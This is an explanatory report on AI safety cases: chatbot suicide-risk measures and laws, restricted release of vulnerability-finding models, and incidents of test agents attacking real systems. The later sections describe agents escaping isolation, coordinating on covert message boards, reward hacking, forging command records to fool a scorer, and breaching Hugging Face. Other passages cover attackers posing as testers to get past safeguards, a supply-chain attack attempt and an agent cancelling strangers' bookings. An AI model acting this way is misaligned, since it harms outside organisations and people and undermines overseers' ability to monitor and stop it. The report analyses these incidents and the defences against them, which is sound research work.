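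A chatbot company can see a user's conversations, the hours of use and how both change over months. The user may tell the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Family, friends and teachers can see whether the person is eating, sleeping and turning up to school. A clinician may know the person's medical history and can ask about it directly. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems held months of warning signs about their son, and that they found his conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

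OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI has since let adults name a trusted contact who can receive similar alerts. Both features work only if someone has set them up beforehand, and a person who feels alone may have nobody to name.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a death in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced most of these measures. Mathias's parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, but that nobody alerted them. They say he had used it occasionally for nearly three years before the conversations changed in January. A limit based only on hours of use might have flagged Adam Raine's account much sooner than Mathias's. OpenAI's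 liability for Mathias's death is also undecided.

Sending more alerts would mean more false ones, as with the phishing filter. Among one million users, of whom 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal intent, a detector with that filter's assumed error rates would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these rare conversations. Showing seven people a hotline number they don't need does little harm, but mistakenly telephoning seven families or sending police to seven homes is much more serious.

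Even a correct alert to parents can endanger a teenager who is writing about violence at home or about a sexuality that the parents would punish. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it the truth. In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers might report imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Referring users to a crisis line largely avoids these problems because they decide whether to call, but they may be in no state to make that decision.

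Collecting the information needed to protect users raises a privacy problem. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over several matters, including its treatment of minors. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent and of failing to take appropriate steps to find out which users are children. A company can collect less data about children and still check ages, but any age check requires some information about every user, including adults.

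### Companion-chatbot laws

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition depends on what the product can do, so it may include general assistants as well as products marketed as companions.

The law requires operators to have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

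Most of these duties apply at the system level, and the crisis services are part of the deployment context. The law doesn't require an operator to alert parents. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which could discourage operators from finding out.

Illinois acted on the deployment context in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The law doesn't stop users from treating a general chatbot as a therapist. A therapist has training, a limited number of patients and, in many American states, a duty to act on a patient's credible threat against someone else. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that, in lawsuits over a mass shooting rather than suicide, OpenAI told a federal court in November 2026 that it should not be held to that standard.

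Schools can act without a new law. Many teenagers first use a chatbot for homework, as Adam Raine did, so lessons on using chatbots could also cover what chatbots are bad at. A teacher who notices that a pupil has become withdrawn can involve a counsellor without reading the pupil's chats.

### Missing evidence on outcomes

OpenAI's published figures measure replies and don't show whether fewer people come to harm. A better reply may or may not change what a person does next. City AM's *ChatGPT* raises this question about the October 2025 results, and the 2026 update does not answer it. No public evaluation appears to show that retraining, break reminders, parental alerts, age limits or California's law have reduced suicides, self-harm or psychotic episodes.

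A trial large enough to detect a change in suicide deaths would be hard to run. In the United States, about 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in that rate, researchers would need to follow more than ten million people in each of two groups for a year. OpenAI has enough users, but it usually doesn't learn who has died. Health authorities record deaths but not chatbot use, and linking the two would require very sensitive data. Researchers could use more common outcomes, such as whether people contact a crisis line or how they feel a month later, but they would need users' consent to follow up.

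From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make each year. A rising number could mean that the chatbots have become better at detecting distress or that more users are in distress.

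## Models that find software vulnerabilities: restricted release and time to prepare

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. An exploit is a method or code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw first, so they can send a model identical requests. A request to check a hospital's records system for flaws could come from hospital staff doing maintenance or from a stranger preparing to extort the hospital. To tell them apart, a provider needs to know who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed to the check.

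### The 2024 estimate of marginal risk

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, they relied on a framework they had developed with 23 other researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide a risk assessment into six steps and apply them to the automated search for vulnerabilities:

1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states might use a model to automate the search.
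2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search with one.
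5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already improved a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from searching for software flaws as low, and said that creating malware needed a separate analysis. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, because a company that can see a request to search for flaws still has to work out whether it is legitimate.

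### What models could do by 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

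In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

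These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended organisations once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack a well-defended one.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the evidence of a jump in AI capability is much stronger for exploitation. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

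To assess how well the model finds flaws, Epoch AI had to rely on company records. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The clearest advance is therefore in exploiting flaws, which Kapoor and colleagues had not rated.

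Models that are better at exploiting vulnerabilities don't necessarily favour attackers overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will help attack or defence more. Defenders, for example, can watch their own networks and decide how to arrange them, though these advantages only help organisations with the staff to use them.

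In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

### False accounts of purpose

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The operators told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked like routine technical work.

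Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and a real tester would have told the model much the same thing. Training Claude to distrust that explanation would have made it refuse the real tester too. The phishing attacker only has to leave out an email's purpose, whereas these operators gave a false purpose that the model could not check. Anthropic discovered the campaign by investigating activity across accounts, and then banned those accounts.

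Identity checks like those Wybitul proposed would not be enough here, because even a verified professional may not have permission to attack a particular system. The provider would also need evidence that the system's owner has agreed, such as a signed contract. War on the Rocks, a publication on national security, adds that an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials. It still supports access for defenders, because someone investigating a break-in has to reconstruct the attacker's exploit and may need a model's help.

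### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing any model as capable as Mythos Preview more widely.

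In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before receiving access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

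A week later, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model of the same class for wider release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company was ordered to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that critical American organisations later regained access to Mythos 5. Running a model on its own servers lets a provider cut off an attacker, but in this case it also meant that defenders lost access within hours.

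Anthropic later relied more on verification and less on a short list of partners. In August, it opened Mythos 5 to eligible business customers through a code-scanning tool. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that these customers must connect the tool to the code repositories they authorise it to examine. This gives Anthropic some evidence about whose code is being scanned, but the evidence is weak for open-source code, which anyone can copy into their own repository.

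Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and members of Project Glasswing move to the "Specialized Access" level. Classifiers block some cybersecurity requests from ordinary customers but block fewer from verified professionals using the same models, so the restriction is a system-level measure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still limits its Mythos models to vetted organisations.

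### A public model with a restricted capability

OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that ChatGPT's paying subscribers and business customers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would receive the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that group through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, which would have less restrictive safeguards.

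With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had restricted the whole model, so a chemist or a translator could not use it either. OpenAI restricted one capability of a model that millions of people could use for other things. This approach restricts ordinary users less, but it depends on the safeguards detecting every dangerous request, including those that come with an innocent explanation. An attacker who finds a reliable way around the safeguards has the full model. Withholding the model prevents this, although an attacker could still gain access with stolen credentials or stolen weights.

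### What defenders repaired

Some partners fixed many vulnerabilities quickly. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Maintainers have also patched a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

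Progress on other open-source software was much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and published these figures on 22 May:

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical, among those checked | 1,094 |
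| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched, among those reported | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to receive some of the reported flaws unchecked. According to Anthropic's count for the same day, quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, or about 6%.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many were still within that period. Some had probably issued patches without announcing them. Others were overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

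The figures for September are little better. Five months after the launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects. By then the 90-day period had ended for everything in the May count, so that period no longer explains why so many of those flaws appear unpatched. VulnCheck also found more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed ones, and it questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% of findings are real. Its count does not prove that most reports were wrong, because a duplicate may be a real flaw that someone else reported first, but maintainers still have to read duplicates before rejecting them.

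The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model's findings were better than those of earlier tools. Since curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, it probably had fewer flaws left to find than most.

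Business customers repaired their software much faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They controlled the code they were fixing, whereas outsiders who find a flaw in open-source software must first report it to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. This suggests that the shortage of people to check and install repairs now matters more than access to the most capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits pay for use of the model, but maintainers still have to find time to decide whether a proposed patch is safe.

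### How long the head start lasts

Restricted release protects software only until someone offers a similar capability without the restrictions. According to 2026 estimates from Epoch AI and AISI, open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months overall and four to seven months on cyber tasks.

The cyber estimate is a poor guide to how soon anyone could download a model able to run a whole attack. AISI says its self-contained cyber tasks cover only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks. A model that catches up on these tasks may still fail to carry out 32 steps in a row or to get past people defending the network. The lag also does not measure how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities a model finds.

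A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would end between early August and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July. Even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026. That rating is consistent with a lag of several months, but it doesn't compare Kimi K3 with Mythos Preview, which was never public.

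The 90 days customarily allowed for a patch would use up about three quarters of a four-month lead, or two fifths of a seven-month one. Many users then take a long time to install the patch. Releasing it can increase the danger to users who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed. A model that is good at exploitation makes it easier to turn that comparison into an attack.

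### Adapting to capabilities that spread

Two years earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. It describes AI harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on capability, such as safety training, filters and restrictions on who may use a model, act on the first two links, at both the model and the system level. Adaptation acts on the later links, mostly in the deployment context.

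One argument for adaptation is that the cost of training AI models is falling. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that took $100 million to train could be matched for $1 million four years later. Many more organisations could then afford to build one, and some would leave out safeguards or work in countries that don't require them.

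A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise smaller and smaller companies as costs fell, and eventually perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable. They think controls on only the most capable models of the day may remain feasible for longer. Project Glasswing is one such control. It delays the spread of each new capability only until newer models surpass that capability, so its value depends on what defenders do during the delay.

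Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, avoidance means making attacks harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements on bringing attackers to justice. Defence means stopping an attempted attack from succeeding, as a patch does. Remedy means limiting the damage after an attack succeeds, through backup equipment, rapid repair plans or compensation. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't estimate how well each would work.

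Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer societal resilience to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands. One of their objections is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. That objection gained some support in June 2026, when one government letter stopped all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people more time but doesn't cure anyone. The paper argues that defenders will waste that time unless someone sorts the findings, turns them into usable fixes and distributes the fixes. Anthropic's patch figures support this argument.

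### Whether to keep access restricted

The case for restriction is strongest while many serious flaws remain unpatched. Epoch AI expects that if anyone could use a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, says developers usually give the model to defenders first, then to customers they have good reason to trust. Each stage gives developers time to learn about misuse before the number of users grows.

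By contrast, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current restrictions are excessive and will probably damage security in the long run. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points to the power that AI companies gain when they help decide which defenders may use the best tools. *AI safety is not a model property* had already reported that security specialists generally think it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. That view supports open access once attackers have an equivalent model, but gives less reason for it before then.

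A technology can help defenders more than attackers and still do harm if everyone gets it at once. O'Keefe made a similar point in a May 2024 post, *Widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk*. For example, suppose each of 100 organisations has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, so ten breaches are expected. A new model cuts the chance to 4% for organisations that use it well, but attackers use it too, which raises the chance to 25% for the rest.

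If all 100 organisations adopt the model, the expected number of breaches falls from ten to four. If only 50 adopt it, the expected number rises to 14.5, with two breaches among the adopters and 12.5 among the others. Open release reduces the total only when more than about 71 organisations adopt the model. Restricting the model until 80 have adopted it would lower the expected number after release to 8.2. If no organisations beyond the first 50 adopted it during the delay, the expected number would remain 14.5.

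These figures are invented, but they show why the number of prepared defenders matters as much as the length of the delay. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

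## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model running in software that lets it take actions, such as executing commands, and work on its own for hours or days. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, so the threat came from the AI system rather than from a person misusing it. Restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives little protection against this kind of threat, because most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

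OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. For the METR report, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

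### The task and the isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products. It also let some agents work for much longer than its customers' agents can.

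Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

Each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off software environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many research workloads shared the same login to it.

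### From messages to a break-in

The trouble started in May, during training, when one agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator access to the service. They used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

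A day later, agents in the new tests had reached the internet again and were exchanging messages by writing them as folder names. METR traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

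The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check their records for cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI did not have.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. OpenAI describes this as a search for solutions. METR, which studied the agents' written reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

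On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents found a way into Hugging Face's own servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and copied four private code repositories.

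Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What training had rewarded

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. The split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to join.

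OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security flaw, copied the original and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine and changed the time there. Training then reinforced the methods that had worked. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

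Impossible tasks and long working times made the problem worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. *AI Safety* quotes one that noted this and then added, "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for looking outside the model is that it can lack the context to recognise misuse, as when it is asked to write a phishing email. This agent had the context it needed and carried on anyway, so that reason doesn't apply here, and a model with a stronger disposition to stop would have helped.

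OpenAI plans to train for that disposition by rewarding safe behaviour in more kinds of training task and teaching models to resist messages from unverified agents. It also plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The August report gives no results for these measures. OpenAI also points out that persistence is useful and that users sometimes want a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

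### What the network allowed

At the system level, the main weakness was Artifactory. Agents needed it to install software, but they could also use it to leave messages for one another, and its flaws gave them a way onto the internet. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but not this indirect route.

The test setup also lacked most of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Replacing a simpler research prompt with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's coding product could cut that rate by more than 99%, without changing the model's weights.

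That figure is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model behind it. The result depends partly on how well that model follows system prompts. It also doesn't show how well the prompt would work once hundreds of other agents were urging the model to join them.

OpenAI's products can also use a second model to review risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

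Some safeguards have to be off during such a test, because a classifier that blocks attacks would hide what the model can do. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have isolated the network more strongly without learning less about the model. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. High-risk code must now run inside isolated virtual machines, with two separate layers of network restrictions.

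### What people noticed

Several warnings reached OpenAI before it stopped the tests.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and had unauthorised internet access | OpenAI did not recognise the wider risk |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the research network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
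| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests two days later |
| 19 July | Someone was using Artifactory's internal accounts in unusual ways | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. One of its teams had seen agents using such a board in May, but that information did not reach the people who could stop the tests.

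OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing what to look for.

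Monitoring also depends on accurate records. The agents developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small tests of this method in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool people, but future agents could use the same method against a monitor.

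Hugging Face detected the intrusion, replaced stolen credentials and cut off access without knowing anything about the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but could not tell which model powered it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face informed law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

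On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, which helped the companies realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage, but only after agents had copied its code, and only OpenAI could shut down the agents.

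### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In late July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving different Claude models. According to *AI Safety*, the agents were taking part in cybersecurity exercises run by outside companies. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. The instructions also didn't limit where the agents could look for the hidden information they were meant to find. The agents broke into three real organisations using only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic found the incidents later, when it reviewed old records.

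OpenAI's agents had to break out of isolation to reach real systems, but Anthropic's agents were not isolated. Anthropic's testers had accidentally given Claude a false description of its surroundings, whereas the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had given it a false purpose. Training a model to distrust every description of its surroundings would make it useless for simulations. It would be much easier for testers to check, before they start, whether the machine can reach the internet.

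An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one reached the same conclusion and stopped. This suggests that training can help, although two incidents in different circumstances are weak evidence.

### Comparing models under the same conditions

*AI Safety* also describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and saw similar behaviour. One agent found a real software project with a name similar to that of its simulated target. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake identities to support the change and pressed the maintainer to accept it, even after someone had identified the code as harmful. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target may install.

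A full simulation avoids this danger to outsiders and lets testers put different models in the same situation. Suppose testers give two models the same task and tools and switch off the classifiers for both. One model might complete an unrequested attack in 25% of runs and the other in 5%.

Because the conditions are alike, the difference would come mostly from the models. That would matter to a company choosing between them, whatever safeguards it planned to add. But the figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its ability to succeed. The second model may have made attempts that failed.

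Neither figure is a real-world attack rate, which also depends on how often agents in ordinary use come across such an opportunity and how often safeguards stop them. If one session in 10,000 offers an opportunity and safeguards miss 1% of attacks, a company running a million sessions a day would see a completed attack about every four days with the first model and every 20 days with the second. All these figures are invented, and a simulation could measure only the 25% and the 5%. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

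Agents also take unrequested actions in ordinary use. *AI Safety* recounts an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to reverse this, but it couldn't. The gym could have prevented this by checking who was allowed to cancel a booking, even without knowing that the customer was using AI.

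### Limiting what an agent can reach

These incidents fit an earlier proposal in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) to limit an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. There is no consensus on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what smaller skills make them up or how advanced they would have to be. Policymakers don't have to settle these questions before limiting what a system can reach.

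Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean what a system is for and where it runs. Using AI in the military to transcribe old documents is much less dangerous than using it to select targets. They call a context high-stakes if failures there would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They suggest that critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, where OpenAI's tests took place, may all qualify. They would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

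Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions determine what the system may do with them. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts. Both are system-level controls. Stix and colleagues recommend that the operator ask whether the task requires each affordance and consider every action it makes possible. The operator should then grant only the permissions that the task needs.

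In OpenAI's case, answering these questions could have exposed the problem with Artifactory. The agents needed to download software but didn't need a shared place to write messages. The operator could have answered the questions without predicting that the agents would cheat.

One objection to fixed limits is that more capable agents may get round them. Stix and colleagues raise this themselves, adding that future systems might persuade people to give them more access, and that companies will want to grant more anyway because a restricted agent is less useful. The Hugging Face incident strengthens the objection, since OpenAI's agents got past its network restrictions by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

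A restriction that stops nearly every individual agent may still fail against a large group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and if the agents can communicate, that one can share the way out with the rest.

Stix and colleagues reply that limits on access should complement work on models, and that operators should reassess them regularly and whenever the risks change. For more advanced systems, they also want testing before deployment, close monitoring and emergency plans. This answers part of the objection, because an agent that gets past one control may still run into another. But the controls have to fail independently, since a single flaw may defeat two that rely on the same service. Stix and colleagues accept that limits on access may not be enough in the long run,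 so the approach gives researchers time to study models' capabilities and dispositions but can't replace that research.

### A safety case without a system description

To limit an agent's access, someone must know what the system consists of and where it runs. Outside reviewers may lack this information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had little contact with DeepMind, and the published paper did not describe the system the safety case covered.

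The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A conclusion that is reasonable for a research team with no access to these products might not be reasonable for engineers who can change them. DeepMind may have a fuller description that it hasn't published. The reviewers praised the clarity of DeepMind's argument and its decision to release its tests.

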